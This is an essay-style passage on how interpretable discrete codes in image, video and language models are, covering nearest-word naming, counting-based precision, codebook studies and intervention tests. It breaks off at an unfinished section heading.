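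To tell the three codes apart, someone has to look at the pictures assigned to each. The ring code and the box code each have 100 pictures, 90 of them from doughnut pages, so a quick look would seem to confirm the name in both cases. The other ten are more useful. For the ring code they might include sushi rolls photographed end-on, and for the box code they would include cupcakes in pink boxes. Comparing a code's doughnut pictures with doughnut pictures that lack the code also helps show what is unusual about them. Kiela and colleagues show no pictures for their three codes.

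An easy way to test this explanation would be to randomly exchange the codes among pages with the same label before training, so that each doughnut page gets the codes of another doughnut page. The codes would then describe nothing about the page's own picture except the dish. If the explanation is right, the training rule should leave the nearest words almost unchanged.

Counting is a more direct way to link codes with labels or words. *Cross-Modal Discrete Representation Learning* (2021) used it to match codes with actions in videos and with spoken words.

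### What a high similarity says about the scores

The nearest words are a better guide to a code's effect on the classifier than to what its pictures show. The scores come from multiplying embeddings by W, so a code and a word whose embeddings point in the same direction raise and lower the scores of the 101 dishes in the same proportions. In the invented example, the box code raises the score for doughnuts in almost the same way as the word "donuts" does, so the name describes that effect well even though it misdescribes the pictures.

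The match has to be very close, though, and a high cosine similarity can hide a sizable difference. The code nearest "donuts" has a similarity of 0.987 to that word, yet the part of its embedding that doesn't point along "donuts" is still 16% as long as the whole. The takoyaki code has a similarity of 0.905 to "oishii", and the corresponding part is 43% as long. The takoyaki code may therefore affect the scores quite differently from "oishii", its nearest word.

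In larger models, a vector's nearest words can be misleading about what it does, even when the match is close. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained sequences of vectors to make the language model GPT-2 perform a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. During training, they also pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of an unrelated text, such as the instructions for a different task. Across five tasks and 62 texts, the nearest words generally reproduced at least 94% of the unrelated text, while accuracy on the original task was less than 2% lower than with unrestricted training.

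Khashabi and colleagues optimised their vectors to produce this mismatch, but nobody did that to the recipe codes. Their model, GPT-2, also has many nonlinear layers, which can turn a small difference between two vectors into a large difference in output. In the recipe classifier, a small difference between embeddings has a proportionally small effect on the scores.

Another problem with the recipe classifier is that its predictions don't determine how similar a code is to a word. Multiplying the second number of every embedding by ten and dividing the second column of W by ten leaves every score the same. In the invented example, this lowers the similarity between the ring code and "glaze" from 0.913 to −0.339, while the similarity between the box code and "glaze" is still 0.773. Two classifiers with identical predictions would then give the ring code quite different lists of nearest words.

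Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed this problem in linear models that recommend items to users. Whether the similarities are well defined depends on how training penalises large weights. With a penalty on the product of the two embedding matrices, any such rescaling gives an equally good solution, and in one extreme case each item is similar only to itself. With a separate penalty on each matrix, the similarities are unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the most meaningful ones. The loss that Kiela and colleagues give has no penalty on the weights, so the scaling in their classifier depends on the starting values and the course of training, neither of which was chosen to make similarities meaningful.

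Steck and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, comparing items by the model's output instead of their embeddings. For the recipe classifier, that means comparing codes by how much each one raises or lowers each dish's score, which no rescaling can change. Each embedding has at most 100 numbers and there are 101 dishes, so a code's dish scores normally determine its embedding completely. When they do, the code's nearest words add no information beyond those scores. They restate the scores in a larger vocabulary, so "takoyaki" becomes "octopus" and "aonori".

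If a classifier has fewer labels, the words nearest each code should therefore be less specific. On film posters, where the labels are genres, a code for guns and a code for dark streets might both be near words from thriller plots. Kiela and colleagues give examples only for recipes.

### Nearest words for continuous features

Kiela and colleagues contrast their codes with standard convolutional features, and for the raw output of ResNet they are right. Those 2,048 numbers have no words in the same space to compare them with. But in their own additive classifier, the matrix V brings these numbers into the space of the word embeddings. Each column of V belongs to one image number. It goes through the same W as the words do, and training changes it by nearly the same rule:

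$$\Delta v_j = \eta \, x_j \, W^\top (e_y - p)$$

where x_j is the picture's value for number j. A program could list the nearest words for all 2,048 columns in the same way as for codes, with no further training. Kiela and colleagues trained this classifier but report no such lists, so their table cannot show that codes are easier to name than continuous features.

The lists of nearest words might well be worse for columns than for codes. Training updates a code's embedding only on pages whose pictures have the code, but it updates a column on every page where the column's number isn't zero. If a number responds to both doughnuts and carrots, training pulls its column towards words for both, and its nearest words may be a mixture. This is a reason to expect an advantage for codes, but nobody seems to have measured it.

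A cluster of pictures can have nearest words even if the classifier uses no codes. They can be found by running k-means on the image embeddings and computing Vμ, where μ is the cluster's centre. Because multiplication by V is linear, Vμ is exactly the average of what the additive classifier adds to the text for the pictures in that cluster. The same method works for a cluster in one block of the embedding, as in product quantisation, if the other blocks are set to zero. This would allow a fair comparison between codes and continuous features, because both could be used to name the same clusters.

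Researchers have since listed nearest words for continuous features in much larger models. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied 15 models that combine an image network with a language model. In nine of them, the researchers kept both networks fixed and trained only a connector, which converts the embedding of each image patch into a vector that the language model can process. The connector does the same job as V in the additive classifier. The researchers then asked GPT-5 whether any of a patch's five nearest words fitted the patch or the rest of the image. GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with people's on 1,020 test cases.

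Krojer and colleagues compared the patches with the language model's table of word embeddings and found a fitting word for 32% of the patches, averaged over all models and layers. They then compared the patches with embeddings of words in context, taken from inside the language model as it processed about three million captions, and the share rose to 68%. A linear connector, which is as simple as V, gave much the same result in the models they trained.

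These figures show that continuous features can have sensible nearest words, and that the choice of comparison words matters a great deal. They don't test the explanation based on labels, because the word embeddings in those nine models were fixed before training on images. The standard was also generous, since a word counted even if it was only loosely related to the patch or described something elsewhere in the picture.

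In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced poor results in three models to "hub neighbours", a few word embeddings that were closest to most patches regardless of the picture. They removed the hubs by rescaling the embeddings, adjusting each number for its own average and spread. Roughly 50–80% of patches in every layer then had fitting words. Hubs can't explain the three lists from 2018, which have no words in common, but they could affect other codes in that classifier.

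Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, also applied the method to cluster centres, the counterpart of Vμ. In LLaVA-1.5, the word fragments "igh" and "jav" were closest to two of the clusters. The patches in each of these clusters had almost the same embedding whatever the image showed, and removing both clusters only changed the model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 52.8. The meaningless neighbours therefore correctly indicated that the clusters carried little information about the image.

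But a word's absence from a patch's nearest words is weak evidence that the patch lacks that information. Only about 2% of patches inside a labelled object had the object's name among their nearest words when they entered the language model. Yet in a small test with an object squeezed into a single patch, the model recognised six objects and, for five of them, also correctly answered questions about colour and number. A patch can evidently carry several facts at once that don't appear among its nearest words.

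### What the codes add

The shared space makes it possible to name image features with words, and the additive classifier has it too. Replacing the embedding with codes makes the features easier to survey, because the 1,024 codes cover everything a picture can contribute to the scores. The additive classifier also has a finite number of columns, but each picture combines them in its own proportions, so the possible contributions can't all be listed.

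A picture either has a code or doesn't, so each code also has a complete set of pictures assigned to it. For a column of V, a person would have to choose a cutoff for which pictures to include.

Clustering the additive classifier's image embeddings could also produce galleries, without changing the classifier. But pictures in the same cluster would still have different embeddings and affect the scores differently, so Vμ would be only their average effect. In the code-based classifier, a code contributes exactly the same amount to the scores for every picture that has it. If the code's name correctly describes that effect for one picture in the gallery, it does so for all of them, including any onion rings that got the doughnut code.

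## How many codes have a clear meaning

Kiela and colleagues gave the nearest words for three codes out of 1,024. Nobody seems to have published how many of the others have a clear meaning. *Cross-Modal Discrete Representation Learning* comes closest. It describes a codebook of the same size for video clips and spoken captions, and its appendix lists every code that occurred in the test clips, including those that look meaningless.

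### Naming codes by counting

The researchers behind that list went through clips with known labels, noted which codes each clip had, and calculated how often each label accompanied each code:

$$P(\text{label} \mid \text{code}) = \frac{n(\text{label and code})}{n(\text{code})}$$

The label with the highest value is the code's candidate name, and that value is the name's precision. A precision of 90% means that nine out of ten occurrences of the code come from items with that label.

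Precision ignores how much of the label's material lacks the code. Recall measures this, as the share of the label's occurrences that have the code. The F1 score combines the two, and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a code occurs in 100 recipe photographs, 90 of which show doughnuts, and the collection has 600 doughnut photographs. The code's precision for doughnuts is 90%, its recall is 15% and its F1 is 26%. "Doughnuts" is a fair name for the code, but a search using it would miss most of the doughnut photographs.

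Counts don't depend on the embeddings, so rescaling a classifier can't change them. But precision alone can't distinguish the code for ring shapes from the code for pink boxes in the earlier invented example, because both have a precision of 90% for doughnuts.

### One codebook for video and speech

The model learns from about 500,000 pairs to match three-second video clips with spoken descriptions. One network divides each clip into 27 pieces (three points in time, with a three-by-three grid at each), and another divides the speech into at most 32 short stretches. The model then replaces the vector for each piece or stretch with the nearest of 1,024 entries in a codebook shared by video and speech.

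Nothing so far makes a clip of juggling share a code with the word "juggling", so the researchers added a matching objective. It turns the distances between a piece's vector h and the codebook entries e into probabilities, then averages these over all L pieces of the clip or caption:

$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{e^{-\lVert h_l - e_v \rVert}}{\sum_k e^{-\lVert h_l - e_k \rVert}}$$

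The result estimates how often the clip or caption x uses code v. Training pushes a clip's estimates closer to those of its own caption than to those of other clips' captions.

The researchers then analysed about 10,000 other pairs, each with one of 332 action labels that were not used in training. They counted all 27 pieces of a clip towards its label, even those that showed only background. For the speech, they transcribed the captions with software and matched each code with the word spoken at that moment.

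In these pairs, 746 of the 1,024 codes occurred. The table gives a few of them, ranked by their precision for an action:

| Rank | Top action label | Precision | Best spoken word | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | juggling | 97.5% | juggling | 36.7% |
| 5 | ironing | 93.8% | ironing | 20.5% |
| 26 | leaping | 66.0% | dolphins | 10.7% |
| 32 | dialing | 60.0% | dialing | 13.8% |
| 35 | dunking | 58.0% | basketball | 11.0% |
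| 221 | dialing | 20.7% | tapping | 44.4% |
| 254 | clinging | 18.0% | bird | 31.2% |
| 742 | baking | 6.5% | cupcake | 9.2% |

Only 33 codes, or 4.4% of those that occurred, reach a precision of 60%. The median precision is about 14%, and 215 codes are below 10%. The 33 best codes cover 20 of the 332 actions, because several actions have more than one code. Surfing and boxing have four each.

The best code's precision of 97.5% is for video and its F1 of 36.7% is for speech, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The seventh-ranked code also has "juggling" as both its top label and its best word. The word's occurrences are split between the two codes, which limits the recall, and therefore the F1, of both.

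### How much of this is chance

If all 332 labels were equally common, a code unrelated to the action would have a precision of about 0.3% for any given label. Even the codes at the bottom of the list have more than 20 times that precision, but 0.3% is too low a baseline because some labels are evidently much more common than others. The researchers don't give the frequencies, though 13 of the last 26 codes have paddling, leaping or autographing as their top label. If one label in 15 were "paddling", an unrelated code would have a precision of nearly 7% for it.

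Rare codes raise the precision figures further, because each code is matched with whichever of the 332 possible labels fits it best. A code that occurs in only 16 pieces of video has a precision of at least 6.25%, even if every piece has a different label.

Pieces of the same clip also share a label. The ironing code occurred 25 times, apparently counting both video and speech, and its percentages are consistent with 15 ironing pieces and one hammering piece. A clip has 27 pieces, so all 15 ironing pieces could come from a single clip. Chance is a poor explanation for a precision of 97.5% but may fully explain one of 6.5%, and the published numbers don't show where between these values codes stop being meaningful.

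### Clear meanings that are not actions

A code with low precision for actions can still have a clear meaning, since clips also contain animals, objects and places. The code ranked 254th doesn't predict any action well, but it has an F1 of 31.2% with "bird". A code for "tapping" has the highest F1 for any word near the top half of the list, though its precision for its best action is only 20.7%. A code ranked 677th has "smelling" as its top label, at 7.5%, but its F1 with "flowers" is about as high as the juggling code's with "juggling". The figure of 4.4% therefore leaves out some codes that a person could easily name.

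It also includes codes with doubtful names. The best word for one of the "leaping" codes is "dolphins", so the name "leaping" may be wrong for a leaping dancer. Another code, just short of the 60% mark, has a precision of 51.0% for autographing, but its best word is "carpet", so it may well represent the red carpets where celebrities sign autographs.

Highlighting can help settle such cases. The model assigns codes to individual pieces of a clip or caption, so the researchers could highlight the pieces with a given code. This isn't possible with the recipe codes, which describe whole photographs. In the printed examples, the highlighted areas show the action and the highlighted speech contains a matching word. But the researchers chose these examples, and they don't report how often the highlighted area contains what the code's name suggests. To find out how many of the 746 codes have a clear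 meaning, people would need to check the highlighted pieces for a random sample of codes.

### What the codes contribute

The same study removed parts of the model one at a time and measured how well it could still find the right match, using photographs with spoken descriptions instead of video. The score is recall at 1, the share of searches that ranked the right item first out of 1,000, averaged over searches for pictures and searches for speech.

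| Version | Recall at 1 |
|---|---|
| Full model, 1,024 codes | 46.0% |
| 512 codes | 46.2% |
| 2,048 codes | 46.1% |
| No matching objective | 45.2% |
| No quantisation and no matching objective | 45.7% |
| No warm start from an already trained model | 41.6% |
| Codes alone, without the continuous embedding | 29.0% |
| Original model, without the added parts | 42.1% |

The full model adds what it gets from the codes to an ordinary continuous embedding. Without the continuous embedding, recall at 1 falls from 46.0% to 29.0%, which the researchers describe as a trade-off between interpretability and performance. The codes still carry a lot of information, since guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. But a person who understood every code would not know what the model gets from the continuous embedding. Quantisation and the matching objective together add only 0.3 points, so these scores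 are weak evidence that the full model relies on its codes. Changing the codes and observing the output would test this more directly.

Removing the matching objective lowers accuracy by less than one point, but the codebook splits into codes for video and codes for speech, so the two no longer share a vocabulary. In the researchers' plots, the link between codes and action labels also disappears.

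Quantisation alone doesn't guarantee that codes will have a nameable meaning. Both versions of the model have a finite codebook, but only the version with the matching objective had codes that corresponded to actions. The recipe classifier can't fail in the same way, because it has no codebook for speech to split away from.

### Why a code may have no name

A code can combine several meanings, as a polysemantic unit does, but quantisation limits this to some extent. Each vector gets the code of its nearest codebook entry, so if two vectors share a code, every vector on the straight line between them has it too. A code therefore can't cover two distant kinds of picture without also covering whatever lies between them.

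However, the dataset may have no pictures in between. With a small codebook the regions are large, and an unusual picture must get a code even if it is far from every entry. In product quantisation, each region covers only one block of the embedding, so a doughnut and a car tyre might share a code because they are close in that block, even if they differ in the other three.

One meaning can also be spread over many codes. In the video model, the best words for the four surfing codes are "surfboard" (twice), "surfing" and "waves". Some of these codes may represent different parts of the scene, such as the board and the water. "Surfing" is then a correct name for each but doesn't tell them apart. If the codes divide surfing clips in a way that has no simple description, more specific names may not exist.

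A code's meaning may also depend on its neighbours. Suppose each picture has two codes, the first either A or B and the second either C or D. Pictures with AC or BD show doughnuts, and pictures with AD or BC show soup. If all four pairs are equally common, each code has a precision of 50% for either dish. The codes would seem useless if counted one at a time, although each pair identifies the dish without error.

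The recipe classifier can't make use of such pairs, but a language model that processes hundreds of codes per picture can.

### Codes trained to rebuild pictures

Many image codes come from systems that are not trained to tie those codes to words. *Analyzing the Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) studies five image tokenisers, which replace each patch of a picture with a code and are trained mainly to rebuild the picture from its codes. Their codebooks contain between 1,024 and 16,384 codes.

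In ordinary text, a few words are very common and most are rare, while image codes are used much more evenly. Giving common items short binary labels and rare items long ones saves more space when use is uneven. This shrank text by 34.9% on average and image codes by only 2.9%. For the tokeniser LlamaGen, the saving was about 0.2%, so its 16,384 codes were almost equally common.

An evenly used codebook is efficient but inconvenient for a person to learn. Someone learning a language can recognise much of an ordinary page after learning the few hundred most common words. With LlamaGen, a person would have to learn close to half the codebook to recognise half the codes in a typical picture.

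Chan and colleagues also found that almost the whole vocabulary appeared within the first 100 pictures. The large number of codes in each picture helps explain this. The Chameleon model's tokeniser assigns 1,024 codes to a picture, so 100 pictures contain over 100,000, and its codebook has only 8,192 entries. But the finding still limits what the codes can mean. A code used only for accordions would appear only in pictures of accordions, and 100 everyday photographs contain only a small fraction of the kinds of object in the world. Most codes must therefore represent things that occur nearly everywhere, such as colours, edges and textures, or else a mixture of things.

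By contrast, the number of different pairs of neighbouring codes kept growing almost in proportion to the number of pictures. If the meaning is in the combinations, a dictionary of pairs would need new entries for every new picture.

### Do the codes match parts of objects?

Chan and colleagues conclude that image codes mostly represent parts of objects, such as a wing or a wheel, rather than whole objects or smaller details. They counted how often each code occurred with labels at each of these levels in about 10,000 pictures. Their main measure, purity, is the average precision of a code's most likely label.

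| Level | Purity, five tokenisers | Uncertainty about the label removed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole objects | 2.3–4.4% | 0.9–13.7% |
| Parts | 4.2–7.0% | 0.1–4.5% |
| Smaller details | 1.5–3.7% | 0.4–13.3% |

With all five tokenisers, purity is highest for parts, but it is low at every level. The comparison favours parts over details because the dataset has 34 part categories and 203 detail categories. The codes do better on details relative to random guessing, which would be right 2.9% of the time for parts and 0.5% for details if all categories were equally common.

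The last column uses normalised mutual information, which measures how much of the uncertainty about a label disappears once the code is known. Parts score lowest on this measure for every tokeniser. The two measures give opposite rankings, so the conclusion about parts has little support.

Both measures probably make the codes look less meaningful than they are. Chan and colleagues describe labels that record which objects and parts a picture contains, rather than what is in the area each code covers. A code for a patch of sky would count towards "wing" whenever the picture contained a bird. The video study has the same weakness because it counts background pieces towards the action.

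Each meaning also seems to be spread across many codes. In pictures that contain a given part, such as a wheel, the most common code made up less than 0.5% of the codes on average, with every tokeniser. Background patches also lower this figure, but it provides no evidence of a single code for wheels.

### Useful codes that people can't read

One possible way to name the codes is to build the codebook from real words. Liu, Yan and Abbeel (2023), in *Language Quantized AutoEncoders*, used the word embeddings of RoBERTa, a language model. Their system, LQAE, divides a picture into 256 patches and replaces the vector for each patch with the nearest word embedding. It then hides many of the words, uses RoBERTa to fill the gaps, and rebuilds the picture from the result. Training changes only the networks that encode and rebuild pictures, and it uses no captions.

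LQAE turns each picture into a string of 256 words and word fragments. Liu and colleagues gave a GPT-3.5 model the strings for a few labelled pictures and asked it to label a new picture from its string. With five examples per class, the model was right 69.8% of the time when there were two classes and 36.5% when there were five. Picking a class name at random would give 50% and 20%. Strings from an untrained version of LQAE gave 14.5% and 2.3%, below random picking because the model had to write out a label and often wrote none of the class names.

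The strings are made of real words but make no sense. Part of one reads "May Banana Sons Lowe Suc 153 Research Lennon Manning", and much of the rest is surnames and place names. Liu and colleagues say that people can't interpret these strings. They explain that training only requires similar pictures to get similar patterns of words, so a picture of a dog could get a text about rivers.

Consistency alone didn't make the strings useful, however. When Liu and colleagues assigned a word to each code from an ordinary image tokeniser, accuracy fell to 3.2% with two classes and to zero with five. The LQAE strings evidently have some language-like structure that GPT-3.5 can use but people can't see. The information is also spread across each string, since using only the first half reduced average accuracy on the two-class tasks from 54.0% to 21.0%.

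Even in LQAE, where each code is identical to a word's embedding rather than just close to it, the word doesn't describe the image patch.

### Symbols that depend on the other picture

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) studies two networks that learn to communicate using a vocabulary of 100 symbols. The Sender receives two pictures, one marked as the target, and outputs one symbol. The Receiver gets that symbol and the same two pictures in random order, and has to pick the target. In a harder version, the Receiver gets different pictures of the same two kinds of thing, for example another beaver and another bayonet. Both networks get a reward when the Receiver picks correctly.

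The pairs learned to do this with 100% success in the first game and 83% in the second. To test whether the symbols had come to mean things like "beaver", Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the pictures with random noise, which contains no objects. Networks trained on the first game still succeeded 95% of the time, and those trained on the second 87%, when guessing would give 50%.

They then kept each pair of noise images and changed only which one was the target. The Sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. If a symbol stood for a fixed property of one image, two images that shared the property would often get the same symbol. The results better fit a symbol that expresses a comparison, such as "the target has more of this than the other image does". A table matching symbols to objects wouldn't show this, because the symbol for a beaver depends on the image it is paired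 with.

Codes from k-means can't depend on a second picture in this way, because the nearest centroid depends only on the picture itself. The experiment is a reason for caution about discrete symbols that networks develop to complete a task together. The noise test shows that networks can communicate successfully with symbols that may have little to do with the objects in the pictures.

### Testing codes statistically

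Codes still have the practical advantage that people can count them. Liu (2026) argues in *Probing the Latent World* that giving two video clips the same symbol amounts to claiming that they are alike in some respect, and that standard statistics can test this claim. Continuous vectors need extra steps first, such as choosing a distance measure or training a probe. A sequence of symbols is also a complete record of what passes through the quantisation step.

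Liu ran 48 clips of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jumping and marching through an unmodified V-JEPA 2, a video model that learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a clip. The model produced 1,568 vectors per clip, and a small added network assigned each vector to one of eight codes. The network used only five of them. Liu used the most frequent code in each clip to represent the whole clip.

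The same code was the most common for all five actions, so the actions differed only in how many clips had another code:

| Pair | Share of clips with the main code | Mutual information | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | about 100% and 90% | 0.036 bits | 0.00012 |
| High jump and kite flying | about 100% and 90% | 0.036 bits | 0.00012 |
| Archery and marching | about 100% and 70% | 0.117 bits | below 0.0000000001 |

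The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the code and the action were unrelated. Mutual information measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about which of the two actions a clip shows. It would be 1 bit if the code fully identified the action, so these codes carry little information about it. Liu takes the result as evidence that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions in similar ways, with small variations, and that it is most sensitive to differences in timing. He acknowledges that eight codes may be too few to separate the actions, and plans to try 32 or 64.

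The p-values are far too small for so few clips. The shares are consistent with ten clips per action, in which case archery and bowling would differ by one clip. If each clip counts once, the standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.3 for that pair and 0.17 for archery and marching, and neither is significant. The test gives the published 0.00012 if each clip counts 16 times, perhaps once for each of its 16 frames. Liu warns that his tests treat parts of the same clip as independent, and that the real sample size is closer to the number of clips.

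The study therefore doesn't show that these codes distinguish the actions, but it illustrates his point about testing. The results are simple counts, so a reader can find and correct the error with basic arithmetic.

Liu suggests a better test for future work, shuffling the labels many times to see how often chance alone produces an equally large difference. The shuffling has to move each clip's labels as a whole. The same method would work for the 746 codes of the video and speech model. It would account for common labels, rare codes and the choice of the best label out of 332, showing how many of the codes are linked to an action by more than chance.

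## Testing whether codes drive the prediction

A code can have a clear name and still play no part in the classifier's answer. How hard this is to check depends on how the codes came into the model.

Kiela and colleagues trained their recipe classifier with codes as its only input from the picture, so the picture can affect the prediction only through them. Only ResNet, which produces the embeddings that are converted into codes, is as opaque as before. Some recent models that answer questions about images have a similar design. In *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026), a language model receives four codes for each image patch. Because the codebook is shared, the researchers could pair one image encoder with five language models without readjusting those models.

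Researchers can also take a trained model that uses continuous features, cluster its embeddings, and describe its behaviour using the clusters as codes. The model never receives these codes, which only approximate its embeddings, so a description based on them may be wrong about the model even if every code is well named.

### Exact contributions to a score

In the recipe classifier, the score for dish y is a sum with one term for each word and one for each code:

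$$o_y = \sum_i s_i \, (w_y \cdot u_i) + \frac{\alpha}{4} \sum_{j=1}^{4} w_y \cdot c_j$$

Here w_y is the dish's row of W, u_i is the embedding of word i, s_i is that word's share of the text, and c_1 to c_4 are the embeddings of the picture's four codes. The table shows these terms for an invented page with four words and only two possible dishes:

| Part of the page | Doughnuts | Cupcakes |
|---|---|---|
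| "glaze" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| "sprinkles" | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "sugar" | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "oven" | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Block 0: ring shapes | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Block 1: pink boxes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Block 2: white plates | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Block 3: close-ups | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The words alone give cupcakes a score of 1.7 and doughnuts 1.3, but adding the picture changes the answer to doughnuts, with a probability of 65%. Without the ring code, the scores would be 2.0 for cupcakes and 1.7 for doughnuts, so the answer would be cupcakes. Anyone can work this out from the table without running the classifier.

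Removing a code is a slightly artificial test, because every picture in the training data has exactly one code from each block. Kiela and colleagues also normalise the codes separately from the text, so deleting the ring code's token makes the other three codes each count for α/3 instead of α/4, and the scores become 1.83 and 2.10. Swapping the code for another from the same block avoids both problems. Suppose a code for domed shapes contributes −0.2 to doughnuts and 0.6 to cupcakes. Swapping it in for the ring code gives scores of 1.5 and 2.6, and the probability of doughnuts falls to 25%.

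The contributions are exact for scores but not for probabilities. The ring code always raises the doughnut score by 0.9 relative to the cupcake score. On this page, that raises the probability of doughnuts from 43% to 65%. On a page where doughnuts already lead by 4.1, it raises the probability only from 98.4% to 99.3%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the dishes' scores, so a code that added 2 to every score would not change them.

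This exactness comes from linearity, and the additive classifier has it too. In that classifier, image number j contributes x_j (w_y · v_j) to the score for dish y, where v_j is that number's column of V. A picture has 2,048 such terms for each dish, but a program could add them up within each block and report four exact contributions without using codes. Codes also let a person list the result of every possible swap in advance, because each block has only 256 codes.

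### From the picture to the code

The table doesn't show why the picture got the ring code. Someone could test whether "ring" is the right name for that code by filling in the doughnut's hole in the picture, running it through ResNet again and seeing whether the code changes. The edit might also change the other three codes, because ResNet's numbers are averages over the whole picture. Kiela and colleagues report no test of this kind.

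A recent image classifier has much the same structure and has gone through more testing. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, took an already trained image network, left it unchanged, and learned a codebook for the vectors it computes at each position in a picture. Their classifier then works in three steps:

1. At each position, compare the vector with every code, and turn the similarities into values that add up to 1.
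2. For each code, keep the highest value found anywhere in the picture. This is the code's presence score.
3. Multiply the presence scores by a table of weights, none of them negative, to get a score for each class.

Each code's contribution to a class is again exactly its presence score times its weight. However, the presence scores are graded, so a code isn't simply on or off as it was in 2018. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 version classified 77.86% of pictures correctly, compared with 80.85% for the ordinary classifier.

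An exact list of contributions can still be too long to be useful. On photographs of 200 bird species, the classifier was right 87.76% of the time with its full codebook. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten codes with the highest weights for each species, accuracy fell to 67.21%. Someone who looked at only those ten codes would therefore miss evidence that changes the answer for at least a fifth of the photographs. Further training with ten codes per species raised accuracy to 86.07%, but it also changed the classifier.

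Janusz and colleagues also tested the classifier on a benchmark that makes small changes to bird photographs. Its accuracy fell from 87.92% to 86.19%, while the accuracy of an older classifier that compares image parts with learned examples fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. This is some evidence that small edits don't disrupt the codes. But the codes matched the bird parts that people had marked, such as wings and beaks, with an average consistency of only 0.47 out of 1. The classifier does use these codes, but many of them are still hard to name.

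### Codes inside a language model

In a network with many layers, a code's effect on the output is no longer a simple sum, so researchers have to change the code and see how the output changes. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) did this in *Codebook Features* with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They worked only with text and left images to future work.

A transformer keeps a running vector for each position in a text. Its attention heads add information from other positions, and its feedforward blocks add the results of processing each position separately. Tamkin and colleagues placed a codebook at the output of some or all of these components:

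1. Compare the component's output vector with every code in the codebook by cosine similarity.
2. Keep the k most similar codes.
3. Replace the output with the sum of those k codes.

Codes outside the top k contribute nothing, and each chosen code always contributes the same vector. Eight codes from a codebook of 10,000 can carry at most 91 bits, while an ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers takes 16,384 bits.

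Tamkin and colleagues inserted the codebooks into trained models and then continued training the whole model. They trained it to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or a character), with an added penalty for codes that were far from the vectors they replaced. On Wikipedia text, one model with codes on its attention heads predicted 46.16% of tokens correctly when they trained the whole model, but only 31.22% when they trained the codebooks alone. As they acknowledge, the drawback is that the codes explain the retrained network, not the original one.

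### Swapping the states of a machine

Tamkin and colleagues tested codes against known answers using an invented machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine moves at random to one of ten others. They trained a small transformer to read the sequence of states one digit at a time and predict the next digit. Each of the transformer's feedforward blocks outputs only 128 numbers, too few for each of the 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit after it to have its own.

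Many codes stood for a single state. One, for example, responded to the 0 in "40". For each such code, the researchers found the neuron that best identified the same state, using a threshold that gave both the same recall. Precision averaged 97.1% for the codes and 70.5% for the neurons.

They then replaced the code for the current state with the code for another state and let the model continue. If the codes work as their names imply, the model should now predict the digits that follow the other state. When they changed the codes in several feedforward blocks together, the predictions shifted on average almost entirely to match the new state, over 500 random swaps. Changing the codes in only one block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect.

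If several layers of a deep network hold the same information, removing one code may change little, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the code is irrelevant. The recipe classifier has no later layers that could make up for a missing code.

The model with these clear codes performed much worse than the original. It used one code at a time in each codebook, and only 63.65% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.77% without codes. With 128 codes at a time, 95.82% were valid, but then a person has to interpret 128 codes for every component and position.

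In later layers, several states often shared a code. These states tended to have similar predictions for the next digit, so the shared code is better described by those predictions than by the states themselves.

### The cost in real language models

Tamkin and colleagues also added codes to a language model with 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and trained it on Wikipedia articles:

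| Model | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| No codes | 50.52% |
| Attention heads, 8 codes each | 46.68% |
| Attention heads, 64 codes each | 48.44% |
| Feedforward blocks, 100 codes each | 42.47% |
| Feedforward blocks cut into 16 parts, 64 codes each | 48.46% |
| Smaller model with 160 million parameters, no codes | 46.75% |

With eight codes per attention head, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary model less than half its size. Cutting the feedforward outputs into 16 parts, as in product quantisation, recovered most of the accuracy lost by coding them, but gave each block 1,024 active codes. The codes also roughly halved the speed of text generation, even with a fast search for the nearest ones. In 2018, codes had made the classifier faster by replacing a multiplication, but here they added a step.

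To see whether codes affect what the model writes, the researchers picked codes that seemed to stand for a topic and switched them on at every position. Without this change, 7.5% of the generated texts mentioned football. The share rose to 47.5% when they replaced one of the eight active codes in each chosen attention head, and to 95% when they replaced all eight. For songs, the share rose from 20% to 32.5% and then to 85%.

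These results show that the codes can push the model towards a topic, but they are weaker evidence about what the codes do in normal use. The strongest version of the test fills all eight places with copies of one code, whereas the model normally always picks eight different codes. The researchers also identified topics by keywords, and their list for football included "player", "goal" and "league", which occur in texts on other subjects. This model had codes only on its attention heads, so much of its computation was still continuous.

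Tamkin and colleagues also compared codes with neurons on ordinary text, and the codes again had much higher precision. But they chose codes that looked easy to interpret and then wrote search patterns to match them, which they acknowledge may favour the codes. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), a later study of interpretable language models, notes that Tamkin and colleagues relied mainly on qualitative judgements of interpretability.

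Information can also bypass a codebook. Each component adds its output to the running vector, which carries everything from earlier layers past the codebook. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) describes a model with a single codebook placed after this addition to prevent this. With this placement, using only one code per position significantly reduced performance, so the researchers allowed several.

Even codes that a model was trained to use may be unreadable. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) studied a system that learns to act in a simulated world and has a codebook built into its model of that world. Its codes were inconsistent, several could stand for the same thing, and they did little to separate different concepts.

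### Codes fitted to a finished model

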